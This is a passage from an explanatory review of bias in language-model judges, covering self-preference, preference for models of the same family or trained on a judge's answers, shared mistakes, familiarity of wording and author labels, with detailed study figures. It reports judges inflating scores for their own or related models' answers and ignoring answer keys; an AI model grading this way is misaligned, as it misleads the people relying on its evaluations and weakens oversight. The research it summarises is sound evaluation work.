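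Errors are more common when the answer is a piece of text. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge model's marks on legal answers with those of human raters who had the official answers. The judge wrongly passed 0.9% of all answers and wrongly failed 10.8%, which means it passed 3.2% of the wrong answers and failed 15% of the right ones. All the answers came from GPT-4o, so the comparison can't show whether the judge would have been equally strict with another model's answers.

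An answer key also works only if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct keys with false ones and told 13 judges to mark answers by the key they were given. Half the answers matched the key, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On science questions with a randomly chosen false key, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 92.7% to 35.1%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The judges often rejected answers that matched the false key. When the false key was the answer the judge would have given, its accuracy barely changed.

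Lee and colleagues' result suggests a way self-preference could arise, though they didn't test for it. If the answer key contains an error or a disputed fact, a judge that marks by its own belief instead of the key will fail candidates who give the official answer, and the judge's own answers are likely to reflect the same belief. The false-pass ratio would miss much of this harm because it doesn't count points wrongly taken from other candidates. Random false keys are an extreme test, and accuracy usually fell much less when the false key was plausible.

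Reference answers don't reliably remove self-preference either. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models score their own and one another's captions for 4,500 images, with and without human-written captions for comparison. After adjusting for each judge's severity and each candidate's quality, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions in both conditions. With the human captions, GPT-4o's self-preference score fell from 1.08 to 0.55, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 1.84 to 2.64. These scores are in standard deviations, so they measure how unusual a judge's rating of its own captions was, and a high score need not mean many extra points.

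Incomplete keys also cause grading errors. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges with no reference answer tend to credit wrong answers, while judges that rely only on a reference mark down correct answers it omits. Averaging several judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) examined keys written by models and attributed 316 errors to missing answers and 33 to wrongly included answers. That proportion is uncertain because the grader that made the diagnosis repeated only 25% of its fail verdicts on fill-in questions on regrading, compared with at least 96% of its passes. A single fail verdict on such a question therefore deserves little trust.

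*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a military planning benchmark, is the closest published example to a test with a secret list. A GPT-5.6 judge marks each plan against 74 to 170 expert criteria, without access to the documents behind the plan. On a sample of 190 verdicts, the judge agreed with the majority of four human planners somewhat better than the planners agreed with one another (0.54 compared with 0.43, where 0 is chance). Models from Meta, xAI and Anthropic took the top three places, so the OpenAI judge did not rank its own developer's model first.

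A judge from a second company produced nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.94. This is reassuring about the ranking as a whole but is a weak test of self-preference. If one model in a list of 20 rose eight places and the others kept their order, the correlation would still be about 0.95. Two rival states would need the judge's false-pass and false-fail rates for each side's models separately. They could measure these on public tasks that a program can check, before either side's secret answers entered the sealed system.

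## Preference for models of the judge's own family

Evaluators often guard against self-preference by excluding the judge's own answers from the comparison. This doesn't remove any bias towards other models in the judge's family, for example if GPT-4o scores GPT-3.5's answers higher than they deserve. Family preference is also hard to distinguish from accurate scoring. Models from one developer tend to be similar in ability as well as style, so even a fair judge from a strong family will give high scores to other models in that family.

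### Adjusting for quality with human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to control for answer quality. They collected 5,364 answers from nine GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral models, which all responded to the same 596 prompts. Some prompts were open questions and others asked for summaries of news articles. Three trained raters scored every answer on six criteria, including completeness, faithfulness and logical correctness. The nine models then acted as judges and scored the same answers with the same instructions.

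The regression predicts the score that judge j gives to an answer:

score = α + δⱼ + βⱼ · (human score) + γⱼ · (own answer) + λ · (relative's answer) + η + error.

The constant α is the same for every judge, and δⱼ is the judge's general leniency. The coefficient βⱼ measures how closely the judge's scores follow human scores, and η accounts for some qualities receiving higher scores than others. Self-preference is γⱼ, which applies only when the judge wrote the answer. Family preference is λ, which applies only when another model from the judge's family wrote it. The two terms never apply to the same answer, so self-preference can't inflate the estimate of family preference.

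Suppose the human raters give the same score to an answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo and one from Mistral Large. If GPT-4o gives the first 0.96 and the second 0.94, and this happens consistently, λ is 0.02.

Every GPT and Claude judge scored other models in its family higher than the human ratings warranted, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, so a test for self-preference alone would have missed their bias toward related models.

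The measured self-preference was small, about 0.02, and most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. But 0.02 is also roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so a family effect of that size could determine which of two leading models ranks first.

The estimate depends on the accuracy of the human scores. Agreement among the raters averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. The two figures can differ this much when most scores are high. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that if the human scores measure quality only roughly, λ includes some of the real difference in quality between families.

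The regression also has no term for how highly judges in general rate each candidate. If every judge rated GPT answers higher than the human raters did, the GPT judges would seem to favour their family even if they were no more generous to it than the Claude judges were. Spiliopoulou and colleagues partly addressed this problem with a check that replaced the human scores with the average scores from one family's judges and dropped that family's answers and judgments from the data. With Claude judges as the reference, for example, a GPT judge shows family preference only if it rates GPT answers higher than the Claude scores would predict. The GPT and Claude families both still showed a substantial preference. The preference also remained when the regression included length and when it excluded the two weakest models' answers.

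### Comparing different judges on the same candidate

Awuni and colleagues measured family preference without human scores by comparing how different judges treated the same candidate. Their panel, the same one that showed strong order effects, had one judge and one candidate from each of four families, and every judge compared every pair of candidates in both orders. A judge's support for a candidate is the candidate's average score over all comparisons with its three opponents, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. Each comparison awards one point in total, so each judge's four support figures always add up to 2.

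The obvious way to look for family preference is to compare a judge's score for its own family with its average score for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other three families an average of 0.460, so it seems to favour its own family by 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a difference of −0.004. By this measure, the Qwen judge is strongly biased and the Yi judge is fair.

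However, the other judges also supported Qwen's answers more than Yi's, at an average of 0.544 for Qwen and 0.421 for Yi. Qwen's judge therefore supported Qwen by 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076 more than the other judges did, and Yi's judge supported Yi by the same margin, 0.497 − 0.421 = 0.076. The first method had counted the higher quality of Qwen's answers as bias, and it had failed to detect the Yi judge's bias because Yi's answers were weaker.

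| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Own family minus other families, same judge | Own judge minus other judges, same candidate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 (0.056 to 0.111) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.102) |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.103) |
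| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 (0.007 to 0.060) |

The first method goes wrong because it counts a candidate's strength as part of the judge's preference for it. Write a judge's support for a candidate as 0.5 + b + g, where b is the candidate's strength according to the whole panel and g is the extra support from this judge. Comparing candidates under one judge gives 4/3 × (b + g), while comparing judges on one candidate gives 4/3 × g. For Qwen, b is about +0.063, which adds 0.084 to the first measure. For Yi, b is about −0.060, which subtracts 0.080. The first method therefore attributes the effect to the wrong judges, but both methods give the same average lift of 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points, because the strengths of the four candidates cancel out.

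The 95% interval for the average lift is 5.3 to 8.4 points. When Awuni and colleagues checked the AlpacaEval leaderboard, the median gap between adjacent entries in the top ten was 1.09 points. This comparison is only a rough guide to how much the lift matters, because support in their panel and win rate on the leaderboard are different quantities.

The lift is also larger than the advantage a related judge gives compared with a neutral one. When Qwen's answers are compared with Yi's, the Yi judge is one of the three that supply the baseline, and it favors Yi's answers. If every judge adds the same amount h for its own family, the baseline falls by h/3 and the lift is 4h/3. A lift of 6.7 points then means an advantage of about 5 points over a neutral judge. Two equally good candidates would score about 55 to 45 in favor of the one related to the judge. If two rival states had to use one side's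 model as the judge, the choice of model could move the result by about 10 points.

### How firm the four-family result is

Awuni and colleagues asked three researchers with graduate training to compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They dropped one researcher whose labels failed standards set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of these had usable verdicts from all four judges. On those pairs, sharing a family with the judge multiplied a candidate's odds of winning by about 1.45, or 1.47 in a regression that controlled for the human verdict. Human opinions of quality therefore did not explain the effect, though they are a rough measure, since the two researchers agreed on only two thirds of the pairs.

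A difference in the judges' ability is a more serious alternative explanation. A judge that chooses only by position gives every candidate 0.5 after averaging over both orders. If the other judges rate its family below 0.5, it will seem to favour that family. Much of Yi's lift could arise this way, since its judge gave its own family 0.497 and changed its verdict on more than half of pairs when the order changed.

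The same problem can inflate the lift of a strong family with a discerning judge. Qwen had the best answers and the most stable judge, so part of its 7.6-point lift may reflect sharper judgement. Gemma's lift is harder to explain by differences in judgement. Its judge was the least stable of the four, and indecision could have raised its family's score from the other judges' 0.459 to at most 0.5, but the Gemma judge gave 0.543. The human check doesn't show how much of each lift is family preference, because the regression assumes that all four judges respond equally strongly to quality.

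No single judge accounts for the whole effect. The average lift was 3.7 points with the Qwen judge left out, and between 7.1 and 9.1 points when any other judge was left out instead. Awuni and colleagues also repeated the analysis in 72 ways, varying the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges, and found a positive lift every time, from 3.9 to 23.1 points. A cruder test, which shuffled the family labels, gave a p-value of 0.038. This test can hardly give a lower value, because four families can be matched with four judges in only 24 ways.

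The models are a narrow sample. All four families date from 2024, and the main experiment ran compressed versions, which store each number less precisely to save memory. Awuni and colleagues repeated the judging with the smaller model of each family, uncompressed, and found a lift of 6.6 points. They present this as nearly identical to the main result, but that result came from larger judges. When the small judges were compressed, their lift was 4.6 points. The difference may be due to chance, since the interval for the uncompressed run (4.5 to 8.9 points) includes 4.6, or compression may slightly weaken the preference. The separate uncompressed results for Qwen and Llama were too uncertain to exclude zero.

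Some runs may also have included self-grading. Awuni and colleagues state that no judge graded its own answers, but the large and small models in each family graded the same answers. If one of the two had written them, its run measured self-preference as well as family preference. The experiment covered only open-ended English prompts, with no closed models and no mathematics or programming tasks.

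### Models trained on a relative's answers

Developers often train a new model, called the student, on answers written by an existing one. The student can pick up the existing model's tendencies even if different companies built the two models. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour such students.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Three copies of Mistral-7B were then trained, one on each set of answers, and so were three copies of Qwen2.5-14B. The copies had not been through post-training beforehand, so they had not already learned from another model how to answer questions. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then each judged pairs of the trained models on two sets of questions, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval (805).

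The preference leakage score compares two judges on the same two students. For each student, let W be its win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and M the average of its win rates under the two judges. The student's excess is (W − M) / M, and the score is the average excess of the two students. If two equally good students each win 62% of comparisons under their own teacher and 38% under the other's, M is 50% and the score is 24%. Each student's win rate is compared with its own average, so a better student doesn't raise the score by itself.

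| The two teachers, also the judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but every large score in the table involves Gemini. With two judges and two students, the score only measures how much the judges disagree, so it can't be used to tell which one is biased. Gemini alone may have favoured its students, or GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, so that each rates the other's students about as highly as its own. Adding a judge related to neither teacher would help distinguish these explanations.

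Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the source of the training answers, using only the Mistral students and the pair with GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between the judge and the source of the training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The source is itself a student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The source is itself a student of the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
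| Same family and same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

The preference was almost as strong after a second generation of training, but much weaker when the judge was only from the same series as the teacher. In the same-series test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. A score of 8.9% means that, between equally good students, each judge would give the student from its own series about 54.5% of the wins. That is close to the advantage of about 5 points that the four-family study implies, although the two experiments measure different things.

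In the last test, the judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. With this number of questions, a score of 2.8% could be due to chance. These older models were probably also worse judges, and a judge that often guesses has less opportunity to show a preference. The fall from 8.9% to 2.8% therefore doesn't prove that the preference fades as the models become more distantly related.

The bias also depends on how the student learns from its teacher. When Li and colleagues mixed the teacher's answers with other training data, the score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no threshold below which the bias disappeared. When the teacher only chose between pairs of the student's own answers, instead of writing answers for it to copy, the score fell to 5.2%. When the student only had four of the teacher's answers in its prompt, the score was −2.7%. The bias was weakest on questions with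 definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming.

The judges could not reliably identify their own students. They were right 30% to 53% of the time on questions where guessing would give 50%. A small text classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. So the students' answers carry traces of their teachers, and a judge may respond to those traces without being able to identify their source.

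Removing some of the traces reduced the bias. Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the answers to neutralise their style, format or wording while keeping the content. For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the format and 11.2% without the wording. For the Llama and Gemini students it fell less, from 18.8% to 14.6%, 14.5% and 18.2% respectively. This test used Gemini 2.0 because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available. As in the earlier rewriting experiment, changes in quality could explain part of the reduction.

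Given these results, a developer's name is an unreliable guide to which models a candidate is related to. A company in one state can train its model on answers from a model built in another, and most developers don't disclose their training data. Even if two states agreed to exclude each other's model families from the judging, they could still end up with a judge whose answers were used to train one of the candidates.

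### Judges and candidates that make the same mistakes

Two models can also make similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this similarity and asked whether it affects a judge's scores.

Their measure, called CAPA, uses multiple-choice questions. It compares how often two models would choose the same option with how often they would do so if their errors were unrelated:

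similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.6 on questions with ten options. If their errors are unrelated, both choose the correct option 36% of the time and the same wrong option about 1.8% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 / 9), so chance agreement is 37.8%. If they actually agree 50% of the time, their similarity is (50 − 37.8) / (100 − 37.8), or about 0.20. Accurate models often agree because both are right, and subtracting chance agreement keeps this from counting as similarity.

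Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions in two forms, multiple-choice and free-response. They calculated similarity and accuracy from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judges marked each free-response answer right or wrong without an answer key.

As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice form, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%, so the judge overrated both models and reversed their ranking.

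Judges also tended to give higher scores to similar models outside their own family. Across the nine judges, the average correlation between a candidate's score and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. Some of this correlation arises because accurate candidates resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the candidate's accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. It was lowest for Llama 3.3 70B and highest for some of the smaller judges.

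A judge without an answer key relies on its own beliefs, so it will pass any answer that repeats one of its mistakes. This differs from favouring an author, because a Qwen judge might pass the same error from a Llama model just as readily. Models from the judge's own family benefit if they share more of its errors than other candidates do. A correct answer key should remove much of this advantage if the judge follows it. The control for accuracy is also imperfect, because it comes from the multiple-choice form, while the judges marked free-text answers.

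Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so a judge from an unrelated company may still miss a candidate's errors.

### Shared parts in image-description models

Koyama and colleagues also looked for preferences of one model for another in the 1.3 million image-caption scores that they used to measure self-preference. They again adjusted for each judge's severity and each candidate's quality, so a positive value means that a judge scored a candidate higher, relative to these adjustments, than the other judges did.

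Four of the models (Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision) use a Qwen language model as their core, although only Qwen2.5-VL comes from Alibaba. Nine of the 12 scores these models gave one another were positive. A fair coin would produce nine or more heads in 12 tosses about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence by itself. Koyama and colleagues add that the count was the second highest among all 495 possible groups of four models, but they don't report how many groups tied for second.

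An older model, LLaVA-1.5, also favoured its two successors, by 1.4 and 1.3 standard deviations. The successors had inherited parts of its training data or components, directly or through an intermediate model, so this resembles the preference for students. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers, also favoured each other strongly. Koyama and colleagues suggest that the two may share training data or have similar standards for a good answer, but they can't check this because GPT-4o's training data is secret.

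### Results that show little or no family preference

Llama judges have shown the weakest preference in several of these studies. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found none in the Llama 3 models, and the score for Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o in the student experiment was close to zero. In the four-family panel, Llama 3.1 had the smallest lift, at 3.4 points. These results show that an evaluator can't apply the same correction to every family. They don't establish that Llama judges are fair, because the studies used different Llama versions and methods.

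A small comparison of newer models found no consistent preference. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can work out what the parts of a small neural network do. Four models explained 84 networks with 163 parts in total. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each explanation with a correct description. The table gives their average scores, out of a maximum of 1.

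| What the judge graded | Judge | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of single parts | GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Descriptions of single parts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Description of the whole task | GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Description of the whole task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.29 |

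On single parts of the task, the GPT judge put Gemini 12 points ahead of GPT and the Gemini judge put it 9 points ahead, so each judge was, if anything, slightly harder on its own model than the other judge was. On the whole task, Gemini's lead was 12 points with the GPT judge and 23 with the Gemini judge, so each was more generous to its own model. Both judges ranked the four candidates in the same order on the whole task, and Khan and colleagues conclude that neither consistently favoured its own family.

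That conclusion is reasonable, but the test is weak. The four-family panel implies that a judge gives its own side 5 points more than a neutral judge would, and two judges doing this would produce roughly the 11-point difference seen on the whole task. The difference could also be due to chance, because one network is worth 1.2 points and the two judges' scores differed by only four or five networks on each set of explanations, GPT's and Gemini's. The judges were also given the correct description, which leaves less room for preference than an open question does. Each judge graded explanations from its own model but from no other model in its family, so the result bears more directly on self-preference than on family preference.

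## Why a judge favours answers that resemble its own

The cause of a judge's self-preference determines which other models benefit from it. Researchers have proposed four explanations, and more than one may apply to the same judge.

| Explanation | Answers the judge would overrate | What should remove the effect |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises its own writing | Its own, and any it mistakes for its own | Disguising the writing |
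| It prefers text it finds likely | Any answer in wording familiar to it, whoever wrote it | Making the answers equally likely to the judge |
| It repeats its own mistakes | Any answer containing the same mistake | A correct answer key |
| It reacts to a stated author | Any answer labelled as its own, even falsely | Removing the label |

### Recognising its own writing

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that models can recognise their own writing. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles from two datasets, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then saw one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model. In one test it had to pick the summary it had written, and in the other the better summary. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50%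 for guessing. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the other models.

All three models tended to prefer their own summaries, but there were no human verdicts to show whether those summaries were better. To test whether self-recognition causes this preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries. Both then succeeded more than 90% of the time, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly in line with their recognition scores.

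The extra training might have changed the models in some other way, so Panickssery and colleagues also trained copies on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These copies followed the same linear trend, with higher recognition accompanying higher preference. The team takes this as evidence against a side effect of training, but the trend could also appear simply because both scores measure how confidently the model chooses, and training for recognition made the models more confident. The recognition and preference questions also used the same answer format, so a habit learned on one could carry over to the other. The team claims only initial evidence of a causal link.

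The influence could also run the other way, if a model claims a text as its own because it rates the text highly. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) found strong signs of this in tests of up to 21 models. The more often a model rated its own text as better in pairwise tests, the more often it claimed that text, with one rate explaining 61% to 89% of the variation in the other. Models recognised their own text almost every time against much weaker opponents, but did worse than chance against stronger ones. Quality doesn't explain everything, though, because 21 of 23 model configurations had an estimated accuracy above chance against an equally strong opponent in the standard pairwise test.

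St. Amand and colleagues also trained three judges to recognise their own text and had them rank answers to AlpacaEval questions. In the training condition closest to the judging task, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by 0.76 places and Qwen 3 30B by 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B moved its own answers down in five of seven conditions. When they instead trained GPT-OSS to identify Qwen's text as its own, GPT-OSS moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places.

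That last result is the best evidence that a belief about authorship can change a verdict. It isn't conclusive, because the training may have taught GPT-OSS to choose Qwen's style. A useful control would be to train the same model to pick out Qwen's text when asked which answer Qwen wrote. If its preference for Qwen's answers rose just as much, the belief "I wrote this" would not be needed to explain the result.

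Untrained judges may not recognise their own text well enough for recognition to matter much. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that recent models are poor at identifying their own text and attribute most text to the GPT and Claude families, even when told which models might have written it. Li and colleagues' judges favoured student models that they could not reliably recognise. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the news summaries, the two GPT judges' self-preference disappeared, although that result is hard to interpret because the reference verdicts came from GPT-5. Recognition may contribute to self-preference, but there is little evidence that it is the main cause in untrained judges.

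### Preferring text it finds likely

A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It can read someone else's text in the same way and measure how probable it finds each token. Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number for the whole text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a judge assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. The judge's average uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means the judge assigns the text's tokens higher probabilities on average.

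In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) tested whether judges overrate text with low perplexity. They used six open models as judges and 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with two answers and a visitor's vote. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared the judges' choices with the visitors'. Four of the six judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did, as did several Llama models in a later test.

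On average, every judge assigned lower perplexity, meaning higher probability, to its own answers than to other models' answers. But when the difference in perplexity was the same, four of the six judges chose an answer about as often whether or not they had written it. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that judges prefer familiar text, and that their own text is the most familiar to them.

Wataoka and colleagues' results for OASST-Pythia 12B fit this explanation poorly. The model favoured likely text more than people did and assigned higher probability to its own answers, yet its measured self-preference was slightly negative. GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference, but the researchers could not calculate its perplexity.

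Errors in the human votes may also explain much of GPT-4's self-preference score. When visitors preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time, and when they preferred the other answer, it agreed 42.5% of the time. The difference, 0.52, is the study's measure of self-preference. Suppose GPT-4's answer is truly better in 90 of 100 pairs and visitors vote wrongly 10% of the time. They will choose GPT-4's answer 82 times, of which 81 are correct, and the other answer 18 times, of which 9 are correct. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the first group of votes and 50% of the second, and so score 0.49 without any bias.

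Likelihood is also a fairly weak guide to individual verdicts. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, so perplexity explains roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge also preferred English answers to Chinese ones when it assigned both the same likelihood.

### Likelihood within a model family

Awuni and colleagues extended the idea to model families. They measured the average log-probability per token that each of their four judges assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. It was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest. A typical token therefore had a probability of about 0.50 in the judge's own family's answers, twice the 0.25 in the others.

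Awuni and colleagues then added this measure to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length. The family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Sharing a family with the judge multiplied a candidate's odds of winning by 1.35 before the change and by 1.12 after it. Between two otherwise equal answers, the one from the judge's family would win about 57% of the time under the first regression and 53% under the second. The remaining family effect was still statistically significant.

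This doesn't prove that likelihood causes 61% of family preference. Training may lead the Qwen models both to write short numbered steps and to score them highly. The Qwen judge would then assign Qwen's answers both higher likelihood and higher scores, but the preference for numbered steps would cause the higher scores. Likelihood may also reflect quality that the other controls missed, since a clear and correct explanation can be easier to predict than a muddled one. Coefficients from two regressions of this kind are also not strictly comparable, so the 61% can't be read as a share of family preference.

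The measure could also understate the role of likelihood because it covered only the first few sentences of each answer, while the judge's verdict depended on the whole answer. A better test would change the likelihood the judge assigns to an answer while keeping the answer's quality the same. The earlier rewriting experiments come closest, but they may have changed quality too.

Chae and colleagues see their results as evidence against the familiarity explanation. Each of their models had recognisable habits when choosing story elements from the fixed list. A simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A judge's own selections should therefore have been familiar to it, but blind self-preference disappeared after the controls. However, they didn't measure the probability the judges assigned to the selections, and the models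 had not chosen the wording. The result is stronger evidence against a preference for familiar choices than against a preference for familiar wording.

### Repeating its own mistakes

Suppose the task is to find the original price of a coat that costs £80 after a 20% discount. The correct answer is £100, but it is easy to add 20% to £80 and get £96. A judge that makes this mistake when checking answers will pass a candidate that answers £96 and fail one that answers £100. It would also fail a candidate that made a different mistake and answered £64.

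This can produce a large bias even if the judge treats every author alike. Say the judge passes only answers that match its own, and gets 80 of 100 questions right. Two candidates each get 75 right:

| | Related candidate | Unrelated candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the judge is right | 70 | 63 |
| Right where the judge is wrong | 5 | 12 |
| Same wrong answer as the judge | 12 | 4 |
| True score | 75 | 75 |
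| Score from the judge | 82 | 67 |

The related candidate gains 7 points and the unrelated one loses 8. Most of the difference comes from shared mistakes, but the judge also penalises the unrelated candidate for being right where the judge is wrong.

The evidence fits this explanation on questions with definite answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges mostly favoured their own wrong answers on the kinds of question they were bad at answering, and Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own. But shared conclusions can't be the whole cause, because some judges in Roytburg and colleagues' test still preferred their own working when the wrong answers were identical. The explanation also explains little about how judges rate essays or travel advice, where there may be no single mistake to share.

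### Reacting to a stated author

Chae and colleagues tested how labels affect scores by varying who the judge was told had made a selection. For each of ten judges, they found 40 pairs of selections that the judge had scored nearly equally in the blind test. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model. The judge then scored each selection separately, labelled either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. No label named a model, so a model's reputation could not affect the result.

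On the seven-point scale, selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled "own" than when labelled "other". The actual source of the selection had almost no effect (0.02 points), and false labels changed scores about as much as true ones. The label's effect was largest for originality and for how well the elements depended on one another, at more than half a point each.

The table shows how far each label moved the average score from the judge's blind score. The gaps come from unrounded figures.

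| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
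| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

Every judge gave higher scores to selections labelled as its own than to those with the other label, but the labels changed the scores in different ways. Six judges raised scores for their own label and lowered them for the other. Claude and DeepSeek raised scores for their own label without reliably changing them for the other. GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the other label, and Llama lowered scores for both, though less for its own.

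The effect was weaker, and not always favourable, when the same judges graded research proposals on a ten-point scale. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The judges seem to have treated proposals labelled as their own as bolder and less practical, rather than simply better.

Labels that name a model can change a judge's scores, but not always in favour of its own work. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saraf and colleagues in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, so that Gemini appeared to undervalue its own work. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), when the label named a rival, a Claude judge rated one text 0.77 points higher and a Gemini judge rated another 0.28 points lower. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on summaries, GPT-4 and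 GPT-3.5 preferred the summary falsely labelled as their own on the XSum dataset, but the swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or to Llama 2.

A judge's preference may also depend on what it has been told about itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) used a word-association test in which models assigned positive and negative words to GPT or Gemini. GPT-4o strongly favoured GPT when told its true name, but when given a false identity, it assigned every positive word to Gemini in three of four repeat experiments. Linking words to names is very different from grading an answer, but the result suggests that this kind of preference depends on the name given in the prompt.

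Labels can't explain self-preference in blind tests, where the judge isn't told who wrote each answer. Chae and colleagues suggest that a judge which recognises its own writing may react as if the answer had been labelled as its own. That would connect this explanation with the first, but they did not test it.

### Which effects extend to a family or a country

Self-recognition should mostly lead a judge to favour its own answers. It would lead the judge to favour another model in its family only if the judge mistook that model's writing for its own, and Panickssery and colleagues saw no sign of that. GPT-4 distinguished its summaries from GPT-3.5's at least as accurately as from Llama 2's. Self-recognition gives even less reason to expect a judge to favour models from other developers in the same country, unless one of them trained its model on the judge's answers.

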